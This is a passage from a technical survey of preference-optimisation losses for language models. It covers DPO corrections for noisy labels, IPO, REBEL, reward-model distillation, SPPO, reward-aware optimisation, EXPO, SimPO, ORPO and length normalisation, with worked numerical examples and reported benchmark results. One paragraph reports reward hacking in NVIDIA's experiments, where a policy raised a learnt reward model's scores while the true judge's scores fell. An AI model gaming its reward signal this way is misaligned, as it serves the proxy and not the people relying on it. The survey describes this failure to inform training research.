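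After a 4–1 split with ε = 0.1 and β = 1, the corrected optimum gives A a probability of 0.875. If all five labels agree, the corrected loss falls without limit, which worsens the problem Azar and colleagues found in DPO. At ε = 0.4, the loss falls without limit even with the 4–1 split. With 40% of labels flipped, even a unanimous preference would produce only 60% agreement on average, so no true preference rate could produce an average of 80%.

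Chowdhury and colleagues avoid this difficulty in their theory by limiting the size of the policy's parameters. Their main guarantee also requires log-probabilities that are linear in fixed features, up to normalisation, and recorded answers that vary along all of those features. Under these conditions, the gap in expected reward between the trained policy and the optimal one shrinks in proportion to √(d/n) / (1 − 2ε), where d is the number of parameters and n the number of records. Matching the guarantee for DPO on clean labels requires about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many records, which is 1.6 times at ε = 0.1 and 25 times at ε = 0.4.

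Their clearest experiment used film reviews, with a sentiment classifier as the true reward. They kept only pairs with a clear difference in score, flipped 40% of the labels and trained GPT-2-large on 10,000 records. After 1,000 steps, the mean reward was 0.99 for the corrected loss, 0.90 for the hinge loss, 0.88 for DPO, 0.83 for smoothed DPO and 0.82 for IPO. DPO on clean labels also reached 0.99. The conditions suited the correction, because the errors were uniform and the true preferences were certain. Mean reward also favours losses that move the policy far from the reference policy, because it doesn't penalise that distance.

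Another option is to put the flips inside the predicted probability and use ordinary maximum likelihood:

−log[ (1 − ε) σ(βh) + ε σ(−βh) ]

The average of this loss differs from the clean DPO loss, as Chowdhury and colleagues object. But if ε is correct and the policy is unrestricted, the minimum is still where σ(βh) matches the true preference rate, because the prediction matches the observed rate only there. The loss also levels off at −log ε for badly misranked records (about 2.3 at ε = 0.1), so a single wrong label has little influence.

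All three methods need a value for ε, which in practice has to be tuned. Symmetric losses, for which f(z) + f(−z) is constant, don't need one. Flipping labels at rate ε turns the expected loss into (1 − 2ε) times the clean loss plus a constant, so the minimum stays where it was. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) proves a policy-improvement guarantee for such losses and classifies *ROPO*'s sigmoid-based loss as symmetric.

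The only convex symmetric losses are straight lines, which push the margin up equally hard however large it already is. The plain sigmoid loss, σ(−βh), is symmetric but not convex. Its slope approaches zero at both extremes, so training largely ignores the records that the policy ranks most wrongly. Even when only 51% of labels favor one response, this loss is minimized by an infinite margin for that response.

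A single flip rate only roughly describes how labels come to be wrong. *RE-PO* lists annotator mistakes, inconsistent instructions, differences in expertise, and careless or hostile labelling as causes of error. These would make some labels much less reliable than others.

### Noise early in training

Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, study how often a model trained briefly on noisy labels with an ordinary loss gives a positive margin to the truly preferred answer in a new comparison. Their analysis covers DPO, IPO and the hinge loss together, and considers both random flips and labels that become less certain as the two answers get closer in quality.

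The theory describes a simple task in which every answer is one of the same two tokens, and each token is the right answer for half the prompts. The network's internal representations of the two kinds of prompt form two clusters on a sphere. Each cluster follows a von Mises–Fisher distribution, the spherical counterpart of a bell curve. Training is short enough that the loss stays within a constant factor of its starting value.

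With enough examples and tight, well-separated clusters, the error rate then stays close to zero as long as the flip rate is below

½ − O( ((2 + γ)/γ) × √(log N / N) )

where N is the number of examples and γ measures how tight the clusters are. The number of examples needed grows at least as fast as 1/(γ²(1 − 2ε)²), apart from logarithmic factors, so it depends on the flip rate in the same way as in the theory of Chowdhury and colleagues. A lemma in the proof gives explicit constants. For γ = 2 it allows a flip rate of about 31% with 2,000 examples but only 1% with 200.

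Random flips shrink the average difference between the clusters by a factor of 1 − 2ε without changing its direction, and early training moves the policy along that direction. One theorem can cover several losses because every record starts at h = 0 and therefore has the same slope, f′(0), so the rest of the curve has little effect early in training. The theorem does not cover where the losses lead after long training.

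Im and Li tested the prediction by training Llama 3.1 8B on Anthropic's statements about AI behaviour, with flip rates from 0 to 50%. Accuracy held up at higher flip rates for a topic whose two kinds of statement were well separated inside the model than for one whose statements were closer together, and the pattern was similar for all three losses. An instruction-tuned version of the model separated the statements more and tolerated more noise, while a smaller model did worse on both counts. Because the outputs were very short, the experiment supports the account of which labels a model can learn, but not claims about the quality of longer text.

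### Differences of notation and of substance

Papers write the IPO loss in forms that are easy to mistake for different methods. Tang and colleagues write it as (βh − 1)², as do Raheja and Pochhi, while Im and Li write (βh − ½)². The first form has its target at h = 1/β and the second at h = 1/(2β), so β = 0.2 in the first gives the same target as β = 0.1 in the second. Both forms also multiply the original IPO loss by β², which at β = 0.1 makes every gradient a hundred times smaller. This scaling matters under plain gradient descent, or when a developer adds another loss term.

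One name can also cover two losses, so a result for "SLiC" may concern either version. *Cal-DPO* (2024) follows Tang and colleagues in using the name for max(0, 1 − βh). According to *RePO* (2025), however, the original SLiC-HF applies its margin to the difference between log-probabilities, not log-ratios, and adds a regularisation term.

*When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?* (Gaikwad, 2025) presents an algorithm that tries to determine whether two losses are equivalent. It breaks each loss into a score for each answer, a weight for each prompt and a function applied to the margin, then puts these parts in a standard form for comparison. Of 33 methods, 25 reduce to 14 forms. DPO shares its form with nine other methods, including smoothed DPO and the corrected loss, whereas IPO and SLiC-HF each have a different form.

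Gaikwad calls two objectives equivalent if they rank answers in the same order, even if their gradients differ. He also writes that equivalent methods share a global optimum, but the three versions of DPO do not. After the 4–1 split, with β = 1 and ε = 0.1, they give answer A probabilities of 0.80, 0.74 and 0.875. After a 5–0 split, only the smoothed version has a finite optimum.

The classification is also inconsistent. It is restricted to strictly monotone functions of the margin, but it includes the squared, hinge and smoothed losses, which are not strictly monotone. Under the proof's definition, objectives are equivalent whenever their scores match, so DPO and IPO would be equivalent because both use the log-ratio. The table lists them separately because the algorithm's identifier also includes the function applied to the margin.

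Gaikwad's framework is more useful for finding differences that no change of scale can remove. For example, GRPO (group relative policy optimization) rescales each answer's reward using the mean and spread of its batch. Two answers with rewards of 1.0 and 0.6 are 2.0 apart after rescaling if they are the only answers in the batch, but about 0.9 apart if the batch also contains answers with rewards of 0.3 and −0.2. In the f(βh) family, the loss for a record depends only on its own two answers, so no choice of f or β can reproduce this dependence on the rest of the batch.

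## Squared error on differences in reward scores

IPO gives every record the same target because a comparison record doesn't show how much better the preferred answer was. A reward model can supply the size of the gap. As in the derivation of DPO, subtracting the rewards of two answers y and y′ to the same prompt cancels log Z(x), so the optimal policy satisfies

h(y, y′) = ( r(x, y) − r(x, y′) ) / β

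for every pair. DPO puts this relation into the Bradley–Terry model and fits the recorded picks. One can also take the scores as given and regress h on the right-hand side:

[ h(y, y′) − ( r(x, y) − r(x, y′) ) / β ]²

At β = 0.5, reward gaps of 2 and 0.1 give targets of 4 and 0.2, while IPO's target is 1 for both. The first pair's odds change by a factor of 55 and the second pair's by 1.2, compared with 2.7 under IPO. If each pair had many labels and people chose as the Bradley–Terry model predicts, IPO's targets would average 0.76 and 0.05, so it would also separate the two pairs, but most pairs have only one label.

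Score gaps also add up across pairs, so an unrestricted policy can meet all the targets at once, whereas IPO's targets can conflict. If the data show only that *a* beats *b* and *b* beats *c*, IPO's margin for *a* over *c* is 1/β. Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, point out that adding a record in which *a* beats *c* shrinks this margin, although it should increase confidence in *a*. The margin falls to 2/(3β). With score gaps as the targets, the extra pair would leave the margin unchanged.

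### Repeating the regression on fresh answers

Even with exact reward scores, the result depends on which pairs are in the data. In the one-parameter example of Gopalan and colleagues, nearly all the comparisons are between y₁ and y₃. Regressing on the true rewards at β = 10 then gives θ = 0.1, as DPO does, and makes the best answer, y₂, less likely. If the pairs are instead drawn from the uniform starting policy, all three pairs are equally common and the regression gives θ = −0.05, which matches two-stage training.

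Gao, Chang and colleagues (2024) propose REBEL as a simpler replacement for PPO. In every round, it draws a new pair of answers to each prompt, one from the current policy and the other from a base distribution μ, which can be a fixed dataset or the current policy itself. A reward model scores both answers, and the regression fits the margin to the score gap divided by β. The margin is measured against the policy from the previous round instead of the fixed reference policy.

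With this replacement, β controls how far the policy moves in each round rather than in total. If each regression is exact, every round multiplies each answer's probability by exp(r/β) and then rescales. If two answers start equally likely and their scores differ by 1.39, then with β = 1 the odds are 4 to 1 after one round and 1,024 to 1 after five, the same as after one round at β = 0.2. Each round has a finite target, but the total distance from the starting model can grow without limit unless the score includes a penalty for it. Gao and colleagues anchor each round to the previous policy because convergence is hard to prove when every update is anchored to the starting model.

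Their guarantee does not require the regression to be exact. It assumes that in every round the mean squared error, written in units of reward, is at most ε on new pairs from the same distributions. After T rounds with a suitable β, at least one of the policies has an expected score that falls short of any chosen policy π\* by no more than a constant times

√(1/T) + √(Cε)

C is the largest ratio between an answer's probability under π\* and its probability under μ. If π\* always gives an answer that μ produces once in a million samples, then C is a million, and ε must fall to 10⁻⁸ for the second term to be 0.1. Gao and colleagues consider a small ε realistic because the policies are large, flexible networks. The guarantee covers only the score r, so it applies to people's preferences only to the extent that the reward model matches them.

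On summaries of Reddit posts, they compared REBEL with a version of DPO that also generated new answers in each round but used the reward model only to decide which answer won. This comparison isolates the value of the score gap fairly well. GPT-4 preferred REBEL's summaries to human-written ones 55.1% of the time with a 1.4-billion-parameter model and 70.2% with a 2.8-billion-parameter model. Iterated DPO scored 47.2% and 63.1%, and PPO scored 51.7% and 67.4%. REBEL moved slightly further from the starting model than either of the other two methods. At 6.9 billion parameters, REBEL scored 78.1%, practically the same as the 77.6% another team had reported for PPO.

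A second experiment limits such differences, because DPO and the first round of REBEL used the same data. Llama 3 8B Instruct generated five answers to each prompt, and a reward model selected the best and the worst. AlpacaEval 2.0 uses a model to compare answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo. On this test, the win rates for REBEL and DPO were 48.3% and 44.9% after correction for length, and 41.8% and 41.6% without it. Two more rounds raised REBEL's corrected rate to about 50% but lowered its score on another test, Arena-Hard, from 34.5 to 30.0. Gao and colleagues suspect overfitting to the training data.

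### Distilling a reward model into the policy

Fisch and colleagues use the same regression once, on recorded pairs and with a fixed reference policy. They call it reward-model distillation because it transfers a reward model's scores into the policy. A developer can compute all the scores in advance, and training then takes about as much compute as DPO. The pairs don't need labels, so they can include answers that nobody has compared.

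Their case for this begins with how DPO behaves on sparse data. Suppose each answer appears in only one record and the policy has a free parameter for every answer. The DPO loss then approaches its lowest value whenever each rejected answer becomes extremely unlikely relative to the answer that beat it, even if the preferred answers are also very unlikely. For example, suppose the reference policy gives A, B and C equal probability, and the only record has A beating B. At β = 0.1, a policy that gives A 98% and the others 1% each has a loss of 0.49. A policy that gives A a probability of 10⁻⁶, B 10⁻²⁰ and C nearly 1 has a loss of only 0.04, even though it almost never writes the preferred answer. β affects how fast training approaches such a policy but does not rule it out.

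This argument concerns which policies minimise the loss, and gradient descent may not reach the worst of them. The assumptions are more realistic than they look, because most pairs have only one label and a large model has far more parameters than there are records.

Distillation replaces the infinite margin with a finite one, since a reward network's scores are finite. Fisch and colleagues prove that the minimiser of the distillation loss is the optimum of the KL-penalised objective for those scores, whether or not the scores come from a Bradley–Terry model. The proof requires the scored pairs to cover every possible answer. If they don't, the loss constrains the probability of C no more than DPO does.

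### Pessimism over several reward models

A finite target can still be wrong, so Fisch and colleagues also consider a set of plausible reward models. For each model, they subtract the reference policy's expected score from the policy's, then subtract the KL penalty. The pessimistic policy maximises the lowest of these values. With a uniform reference policy and β = 1, suppose one model scores A above B by 1 and another by 3. The pessimistic policy gives A a probability of 0.73, whereas the second model alone would give 0.95. If instead one model scores A above B by 1 and the other scores B above A by 1, the pessimistic policy is the reference policy. The set therefore needs to be narrow enough for the policy to learn, yet broad enough to include at least one good model.

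To turn this into a loss, they show that the pessimistic policy is the optimal policy for whichever reward model in the set has its optimal policy closest to the reference policy. For this to hold, the set must include weighted averages of its members. In the case with opposite preferences, for example, the pessimistic policy comes from the average of the two models, which is indifferent. Closeness is measured by KL(π_ref, π), which reverses the arguments of the usual penalty and so averages over answers from the reference policy. The training loss adds this divergence, with a small weight, to the squared error against whichever reward model the policy matches best.

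The added term also determines the probability of C. Among all policies that make A four times as likely as B, KL(π_ref, π) is smallest for the one that keeps C at its reference probability of one third and gives A 0.53 and B 0.13. Even with a single reward model, the term makes training pessimistic over all scores within some distance of that model's scores.

For their main experiment, Fisch and colleagues trained a reward model on human comparisons of Reddit summaries and treated it as the truth, using it to relabel the data and later to evaluate the results. They then selected training sets of 30,000 pairs in which the longer summary won between 20% and 80% of the time. This reward model scored the longer summary higher in 61% of pairs with clearly different lengths, so the sets that favoured short summaries were the most misleading. Distillation from a reward model fitted to the same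 biased set beat both DPO and IPO when the longer summary won at most 50% or more than 60% of the time.

In the misleading sets, five reward models with different length biases usually did better than one. A policy trained on data that favoured short summaries often matched a reward model with the opposite bias. The gain depended on knowing which bias to vary. Using successive saved versions of one reward model instead gave no gain.

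Without a planted bias, little of the advantage remained. On Anthropic's helpfulness data, with a Gemini model as the judge, the policy distilled from one reward model and the DPO policy each won 48.2% of comparisons. The policy distilled from five reward models won 49.7% against DPO and lost 46.9%.

### Regressing each answer on its win rate

A single score per answer can also come from comparisons with other answers. Self-play preference optimization (SPPO), from Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, uses an answer's win rate against the current policy. In each round the policy writes several answers to a prompt, and PairRM, a preference model with 0.4 billion parameters, estimates how often each would beat the others. The loss for one answer is

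[ log( π(y | x) / π_t(y | x) ) − ( win rate − ½ ) / β ]²

where π_t is the policy from the previous round. An answer that wins half its comparisons should keep its probability. One that always wins has a target of 1/(2β), and one that always loses has −1/(2β).

SPPO regresses the log-ratio of each answer separately, so log Z doesn't cancel, and the loss replaces β log Z with ½. This is exact only if every answer has the same win rate. Otherwise β log Z is greater than ½, because a policy's average win rate against itself is always ½ and the exponential function is convex. In the two-answer example with 80% preferring A, the win rates are 0.65 and 0.35. The error in log Z is only 0.01 at β = 1 but grows to 0.86 at β = 0.1, where the target for A requires a probability of 2.24. The best fit then gives A a probability of 0.90, while the exact update gives 0.95. Gao and colleagues criticise the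 constant for this reason and use pairs to avoid it.

For a single pair with a clear winner, SPPO pushes the winner's probability above its previous value and the loser's below. DPO, IPO and REBEL constrain only the margin between the two, so any change in the probabilities that produces the right margin would satisfy them.

Wu and colleagues prove that the average of the policies from T rounds approaches a Nash equilibrium, a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. The remaining gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√T. The proof requires exact win rates, the exact log Z, a policy that can fit every target and a β that grows with √T. The equilibrium is defined without a KL penalty, unlike the one that Calandriello and colleagues study.

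SPPO reached a length-corrected win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0 of 38.8% when starting from Llama 3 8B Instruct and 28.5% when starting from Mistral 7B Instruct. Wu and colleagues report that iterated DPO and IPO tended to get worse on other benchmarks as training optimised PairRM scores, while SPPO kept improving. A later variant, *S-SPPO* (2026), adjusts how far the win-rate target lies from ½ according to how similar the two answers are in meaning.

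### Whether a score target makes training stable

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-aware Preference Optimization*, tested the squared error separately from the use of scores. Their framework, developed at NVIDIA, fits βh to a reward gap under a choice of distance. One choice is half the squared difference. Another converts both gaps into preference probabilities with the sigmoid and takes the KL divergence between them, which is the version NVIDIA used for Nemotron-4 340B. IPO is the squared version with every gap fixed at ½, and DPO is the KL version with every gap set to infinity. (Fisch and colleagues describe IPO as a score of 1 for the preferred answer and 0 for the rejected one, but that gap would double IPO's target.)

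The squared error and the KL divergence both have their minimum at the same finite margin, so a finite target doesn't require a squared error. But if the target gap is 10 and βh is 0, the slope is 10 for the squared error and 0.5 for the KL divergence, so one extreme score can dominate a training step under the squared error.

The researchers used a large reward model as the true judge and fine-tuned Llama 3 models of 8 and 70 billion parameters. The table gives each trained policy's win rate against the starting model, according to the judge.

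| Loss | Answers | Scores from | 8B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | recorded | judge, winner only | 70.5% | 81.7% |
| KL version | recorded | judge | 69.1% | 78.7% |
| Squared version | recorded | judge | 63.3% | 72.1% |
| KL version | fresh | judge | 78.6% | 85.7% |
| Squared version | fresh | judge | 77.9% | 78.5% |
| KL version | fresh | learnt model | 57.3% | 52.9% |
| Squared version | fresh | learnt model | 57.3% | 52.6% |

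On recorded answers, the squared error did worse than DPO, even though it used the judge's exact scores and DPO used only which answer had won. Win rate doesn't account for how far training has moved a policy, so DPO may have gained some of its lead by moving the policy further. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that knowing the gap between scores is enough to improve training.

On fresh answers, the squared version has the same gradient as REINFORCE leave-one-out, a reinforcement learning method that compares each answer's score with the average of the others. Sun and colleagues report that training with the squared version "exploded in the middle", even though the loss has a finite minimum. The KL version stayed stable in all their runs and moved away from the reference policy more slowly. The squared version's steeper slopes may be the cause, although the experiment doesn't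 isolate their effect.

The last two rows show results when the scores are wrong. Sun and colleagues trained a reward model on the recorded preferences and used it to score answers the policy generated. The reward model's scores kept rising while the judge's fell, which is reward hacking. The 70-billion-parameter policies barely beat their starting point, although DPO had achieved an 81.7% win rate with the same preference data.

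An exact regression copies the score model's errors into the policy. If the model overrates an answer by 0.5, that answer's odds against a correctly scored one are too high by a factor of exp(0.5/β), which is 1.6 at β = 1 and 148 at β = 0.1. Scoring more pairs with the same model would not average this error out, although more data might average out random labelling mistakes. The policy also picks up the score model's stylistic biases. When Gao and colleagues trained an image model on scores from an aesthetics predictor that rates artwork highest, both REBEL and PPO shifted its outputs from plain pictures to artistic drawings.

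How strongly a given β restrains the policy also depends on the scale of the reward model's scores, because doubling every score has the same effect as halving β. If an overfitted reward model scores two answers 20 apart, the target at β = 0.1 is 200, which is finite but leaves almost no restraint.

The failure with a learnt reward model seems to conflict with the results of Fisch and colleagues, whose distilled policies beat DPO even though their reward models were trained only on the biased training set. The most likely explanation is that distillation used the reward model to score only the recorded pairs it had been trained on, whereas the NVIDIA policies could keep producing new answers until they produced ones that the reward model overrated.

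## What the reference policy contributes, and losses that drop it

Nearly all the losses so far score an answer by how much its probability has changed since some earlier version of the policy. Rearranging the margin separates the two policies:

h = log( π(y⁺ | x) / π(y⁻ | x) ) − log( π_ref(y⁺ | x) / π_ref(y⁻ | x) )

Training changes only the policy's log-odds. The reference policy's log-odds are constant for each record and set the zero point of the margin, where the policy favours y⁺ exactly as much as the reference policy does.

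At that zero point, the two answers can be far from equally likely, so a positive margin doesn't always make the preferred answer the more likely one. If the reference policy gives the preferred answer a probability of 0.01 and the rejected one 0.5, h must exceed log 50, about 3.9, before the preferred answer becomes more likely. At β = 1, this requires the DPO loss to fall from 0.69 to 0.02.

If the reference policy strongly favors the rejected answer, longer DPO training may never reverse that ranking. At the minimum of the expected DPO loss, the policy's odds of producing one answer over another equal the reference policy's odds times the preference odds raised to the power 1/β. Suppose 80% of people prefer the first answer, but the reference policy produces the second 50 times as often. With β = 1, the optimal odds are 4/50, so the trained policy should still produce the second answer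 12.5 times as often as the first. The first answer becomes more likely only if β is below about 0.35. The KL penalty is meant to work this way, because the reference policy holds what the model already knows about text and the comparisons adjust it. The penalty does harm when the reference policy is badly wrong about a pair.

### How often trained models rank the answers correctly

Ranking accuracy is the share of records in which the policy gives the preferred answer the higher probability. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* measured it in 2024 for four public models with 7 billion parameters: Zephyr, Tülu 2, Gemma and Llama 2 Chat. On one validation set they scored between 40% and 42%. Preferred answers are usually longer, and longer answers tend to have lower probabilities because they have more tokens, which probably explains the scores below 50%. With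 log-probabilities averaged per token, the models scored 53% or 54%, little better than guessing.

The researchers also calculated the accuracy that exact optimisation would give. For whole-answer probabilities, the median over a range of β was between 93% and 99%. These figures are generous because the calculation used a preference rate just below 1 for pairs on which all raters agreed, which makes the optimal odds very large. Real training stops well before this optimum. In a DPO run with Pythia 2.8B on Anthropic's HH data, fewer than 10% of the pairs that started in the wrong order had been corrected when the validation loss was lowest. Most of the progress came from widening the margin on pairs that were already in the right order. GPT-2 and Llama 2 7B behaved similarly.

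A large error in the reference policy is especially hard to correct. If the rejected answer's log-probability starts 40 higher than the chosen answer's, as can easily happen when the two differ in length, the DPO loss at β = 0.1 has to fall to 0.018 before the chosen answer becomes the more likely one. The pairs that were hardest to correct were also substantially longer than the easy ones.

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) made a similar measurement at about the same time in *SimPO*, using a model they had trained with DPO on UltraFeedback. In almost half of the training pairs with a positive margin, the preferred answer had a lower average log-probability than the rejected one.

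Ranking accuracy does not measure quality, however, since a policy can evidently learn to order the recorded answers while getting worse at writing its own. In the Pythia run, ranking accuracy and win rate both rose early on. Later the win rate fell, even though ranking accuracy and test loss were still improving. The researchers also multiplied the reference term by factors from 0 to 2, and found that ranking accuracy and win rate agreed better when the factor was large.

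### An alternative with a separate anchor

Hu and colleagues object that losses built on the margin move the policy by the same amount whether or not the reference policy was already good. Suppose 80% of people prefer A to B on each of two prompts, and the reference policy gives A a probability of 0.5 on the first and 0.8 on the second. At β = 1, minimizing the DPO loss adds 1.39 to A's log-odds on both prompts, which raises A's probability to 0.80 on the first and 0.94 on the second. If the policy should match the preference shares, training corrects the first prompt but moves the second away from a probability that was already right.

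Their proof generalises this example. For a prompt with a single pair of answers, the loss depends on the policy only through h and on the data only through the preference rate. Two prompts with the same preference rate therefore have the same optimal h, even if the reference policy's probabilities for their answers differ. The result holds for DPO, IPO and every other loss that rises steadily on either side of its lowest point, as well as for versions that replace the logarithm in the margin with another increasing function.

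The proof is sound, but the fault lies in the KL-penalised objective and is not specific to the single-loss methods. Two-stage training with an exact reward model would also reach 0.94. A developer who wants the best answer every time might consider the change an improvement. Hu and colleagues prefer the shares because these preserve variety, for example between two answers that people like almost equally.

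Their alternative, explicit preference optimization (EXPO), comes in two versions. One takes the reference policy out of the margin and puts it in a separate term:

log( 1 + π(y⁻ | x) / π(y⁺ | x) ) + λ KL(π_ref, π)

The log term is the DPO loss with β = 1 and no reference policy. Minimising the KL term is equivalent to maximum-likelihood training on answers sampled from the reference policy, so this term needs no preference labels. Suppose there are only two answers, a share p of the labels prefers A, and the reference policy gives A a probability ρ. The loss is then lowest when the model gives A a probability of (p + λρ)/(1 + λ). With λ = 1, the two prompts above end at 0.65 and 0.80, and the one where the reference policy already matched the labels doesn't change. The optimum is finite even when all labels prefer A. With λ = 1 and a uniform reference policy, it gives A a probability of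 0.75.

The other version is a regression. Let q be π(y⁺ | x) / ( π(y⁺ | x) + π(y⁻ | x) ) and q_ref the same quantity for the reference policy. The loss is

[ q − ( λ q_ref + 1 − λ ) ]²

As in IPO, the loss uses a single label in place of the unknown preference rate p, and with many labels it is minimized at q = λ q_ref + (1 − λ)p. In the example with probabilities of 0.01 and 0.5, p = 0.8 and λ = 0.2 give q = 0.64, so the preferred answer becomes the more likely one.

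Both versions compare the probabilities of whole answers, which is awkward when the lengths differ. If a long preferred answer starts with a log-probability 40 below that of a short rival, q is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸. The slope of the regression loss with respect to the log-odds is proportional to q(1 − q), so the record has almost no effect on training. Such a record has a strong effect on training in the version with the KL term, but if 80% prefer the long answer, the preference term is lowest only when that exact text is four times as likely as the short one.

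Hu and colleagues found that EXPO recovered the simulated preference shares of 60%, 30% and 10% in the test where DPO and IPO had collapsed onto the first answer. In another simulation, it preserved a good policy on one prompt while improving a poor policy on another. Success in these tests means matching the shares, so they mainly confirm the derivation.

They also trained a version of Llama 3 8B. Against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2, the regression loss and DPO both won 14.6% of comparisons. Corrected for length, the win rates were 20.3% for EXPO, 16.7% for DPO and 13.3% for IPO. The DPO and IPO runs reused settings that Meng and colleagues had tuned, but with a different batch size, which may have put them at a disadvantage. Separate tests on the HH data fit the theory better. EXPO's answers to the same prompt were more varied than DPO's on all three measures.

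### SimPO

Meng and colleagues remove the reference policy altogether. If a constant replaces π_ref in DPO, the reference log-odds vanish and the loss depends only on log π(y⁺ | x) − log π(y⁻ | x). To keep long answers from losing merely because they contain more tokens, SimPO divides each log-probability by its answer's number of tokens, n⁺ or n⁻. It then subtracts a fixed margin γ:

−log σ( (β/n⁺) log π(y⁺ | x) − (β/n⁻) log π(y⁻ | x) − γ )

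DPO subtracts β times the reference log-odds, which differ from record to record, while SimPO subtracts the same γ everywhere. SimPO's recommended values are 2.0 to 2.5 for β and 0.5 to 1.5 for γ. With β = 2 and γ = 1, a record's weight falls to one half once the preferred answer leads by 0.5 in average log-probability per token. The loss keeps falling beyond that point, whereas IPO's loss reaches its minimum at its target. Unanimous labels therefore still push the SimPO policy without limit.

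The argument for the average is that it matches generation, which involves no reference policy. The match is loose, because a model samples one token at a time from π, and *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* points out that nobody knows how to sample from a length-normalised likelihood. Experiments support the average more strongly. Removing the division by length cut the length-corrected win rate of a Mistral 7B model from 21.5% to 11.9% and led to long, repetitive text. Setting γ to zero instead cut the win rate to 16.8%. As γ increased, the model ranked more held-out pairs correctly, but its win rate rose and then fell.

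### ORPO

Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, start from ordinary supervised fine-tuning. They trained a small model, OPT-350M, only on the preferred answers in the HH data and found that the rejected answers became more likely as well. Likelihood training teaches the model to write dialogue, but nothing in it discourages the worse reply. ORPO (odds ratio preference optimization) therefore adds a comparison:

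−log P(y⁺) − λ log σ( log[ P(y⁺) / (1 − P(y⁺)) ] − log[ P(y⁻) / (1 − P(y⁻)) ] )

Here P(y) is the exponential of the average log-probability per token, so ORPO also normalises for length. Hong and colleagues call P/(1 − P) the odds of generating the answer, but that is true only for one-token answers. For example, a three-token answer with a probability of 0.1 has P = 0.46 and P/(1 − P) = 0.87, but its actual odds are 0.11.

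ORPO uses an odds ratio instead of a plain probability ratio to make the comparison milder. If the chosen and rejected answers have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5, the log of the probability ratio is 0.18 and the log of the odds ratio is 0.41. The sigmoid therefore flattens at a smaller gap between the probabilities, which reduces the pressure to suppress the rejected answer. In the larger runs, λ, the weight on the odds-ratio term, was between 0.1 and 0.25, so the likelihood term dominated.

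ORPO's likelihood term ties the policy to the preferred answers in the dataset instead of to the starting model, which is preferable only if those answers are better than what the model already writes. *RainbowPO* (2024) notes that ORPO resembles CPO, which also combines a likelihood term with a comparison and uses no reference policy.

ORPO was designed to make a separate supervised fine-tuning stage unnecessary, but Meng and colleagues got better results when they applied it to a model that had already been fine-tuned. Hong and colleagues found that models trained with ORPO gave more similar answers to the same prompt than models trained with DPO. However, their DPO models were poor, and incoherent text can look varied, so the comparison may overstate how much diversity ORPO loses.

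### Where each loss leads, and what dropping the reference costs

The table gives A's probability at the minimum of each loss when A and B are single tokens and the labels split 4–1 in favour of A. The columns differ only in the probability that the reference policy gives A.

| Loss | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, β = 1 | 0.08 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| IPO, β = 1 | 0.03 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| EXPO with KL term, λ = 1 | 0.41 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
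| EXPO regression, λ = 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| SimPO, β = 2, γ = 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| ORPO, λ = 0.1 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.78 |

DPO and IPO add a fixed amount to the reference log-odds, and EXPO averages the reference policy with the preferences. SimPO and ORPO drop the reference policy, and their minimum is the same whatever model training starts from. Reaching that minimum would correct a bad reference policy but also discard a good one. In practice, the starting model still matters because training stops long before the minimum.

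Dropping the reference policy is more serious for answers that appear in no comparison. Replacing it with a uniform distribution turns the KL penalty into a bonus for randomness, and nothing then makes the optimal policy favour fluent text over gibberish that nobody has rated. SimPO also divides by length, which takes it further from the KL-penalised objective, so DPO's link to two-stage training no longer applies. A policy trained this way stays coherent only because of its starting point and a short training run. Hu and colleagues conclude that training SimPO to convergence is never feasible.

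Meng and colleagues attribute the modest KL divergence they measured to a small learning rate, varied data and the general robustness of language models. They measured it on held-out preferred answers, so they could have missed a drift toward text unlike anything in the dataset. Raising β reduced the divergence in both SimPO and DPO, but more in DPO. They saw no collapse in well-tuned runs, although they warn that SimPO could in principle reach a low loss while producing degenerate output.

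Dropping the reference policy saves computation and memory. SimPO ran about 20% faster than a standard DPO implementation and used about 10% less memory per GPU. ORPO needs two forward passes per record, while DPO needs four. But according to Lambert, storing the reference log-probabilities in advance halves DPO's peak memory. The savings are therefore a weak reason to give up the reference policy unless training keeps generating new answers.

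### Sums, averages and length

The log-ratio in DPO and IPO is a sum over tokens. A rise of 0.05 in every token's log-probability adds 1 to the log-ratio of a 20-token answer and 10 to that of a 200-token answer. If these two answers form a pair, the margin rises by 9 if the longer one was preferred and falls by 9 if it was rejected, although the policy has learnt nothing about which is better.

The reference policy offsets part of the length effect, because its log-probability also falls as an answer gets longer. Meng and colleagues measured the rank correlation between answer length and average log-probability after training. It was 0.82 for SimPO without the division by length, 0.59 for DPO and 0.34 for full SimPO. (Whether models learn to write longer answers is a separate matter, and DPO's were about as long as SimPO's.)

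If IPO sums log-ratios over tokens, long and short pairs have the same target for the gap between the preferred and rejected answers' log-ratios, which is 5 at β = 0.1. Two 20-token answers reach it if the preferred answer's log-ratio rises by 0.125 per token and the rejected answer's falls by the same amount, while two 200-token answers need a change of only 0.0125 per token. Averaging the log-ratios over tokens makes the required change per token the same for both lengths.

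Averaging does not remove length from the result, though. If the average log-ratio has to equal w(y)/β minus a constant c, where w(y) is the win rate, the optimal policy becomes

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp( n ( w(y)/β − c ) )

for an answer of n tokens. Where the inner bracket is 0.05, a 20-token answer becomes 2.7 times as likely and a 200-token answer about 22,000 times. This is no longer the optimum that Azar and colleagues derived, because the effective penalty on an answer is now β/n.

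Papers do not always state whether they sum or average the log-ratios over tokens. Hu and colleagues report that developers commonly normalise DPO-like losses for length without mentioning it, citing a 2024 code change in TRL, an open-source training library. The same β can then set very different targets. At β = 0.5, the value Hu and colleagues reused for IPO, the target margin for two 200-token answers is 1 in total if the code sums the log-ratios, but 1 per token, or 200 in total, if it averages them.

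## When the preferred answer also loses probability

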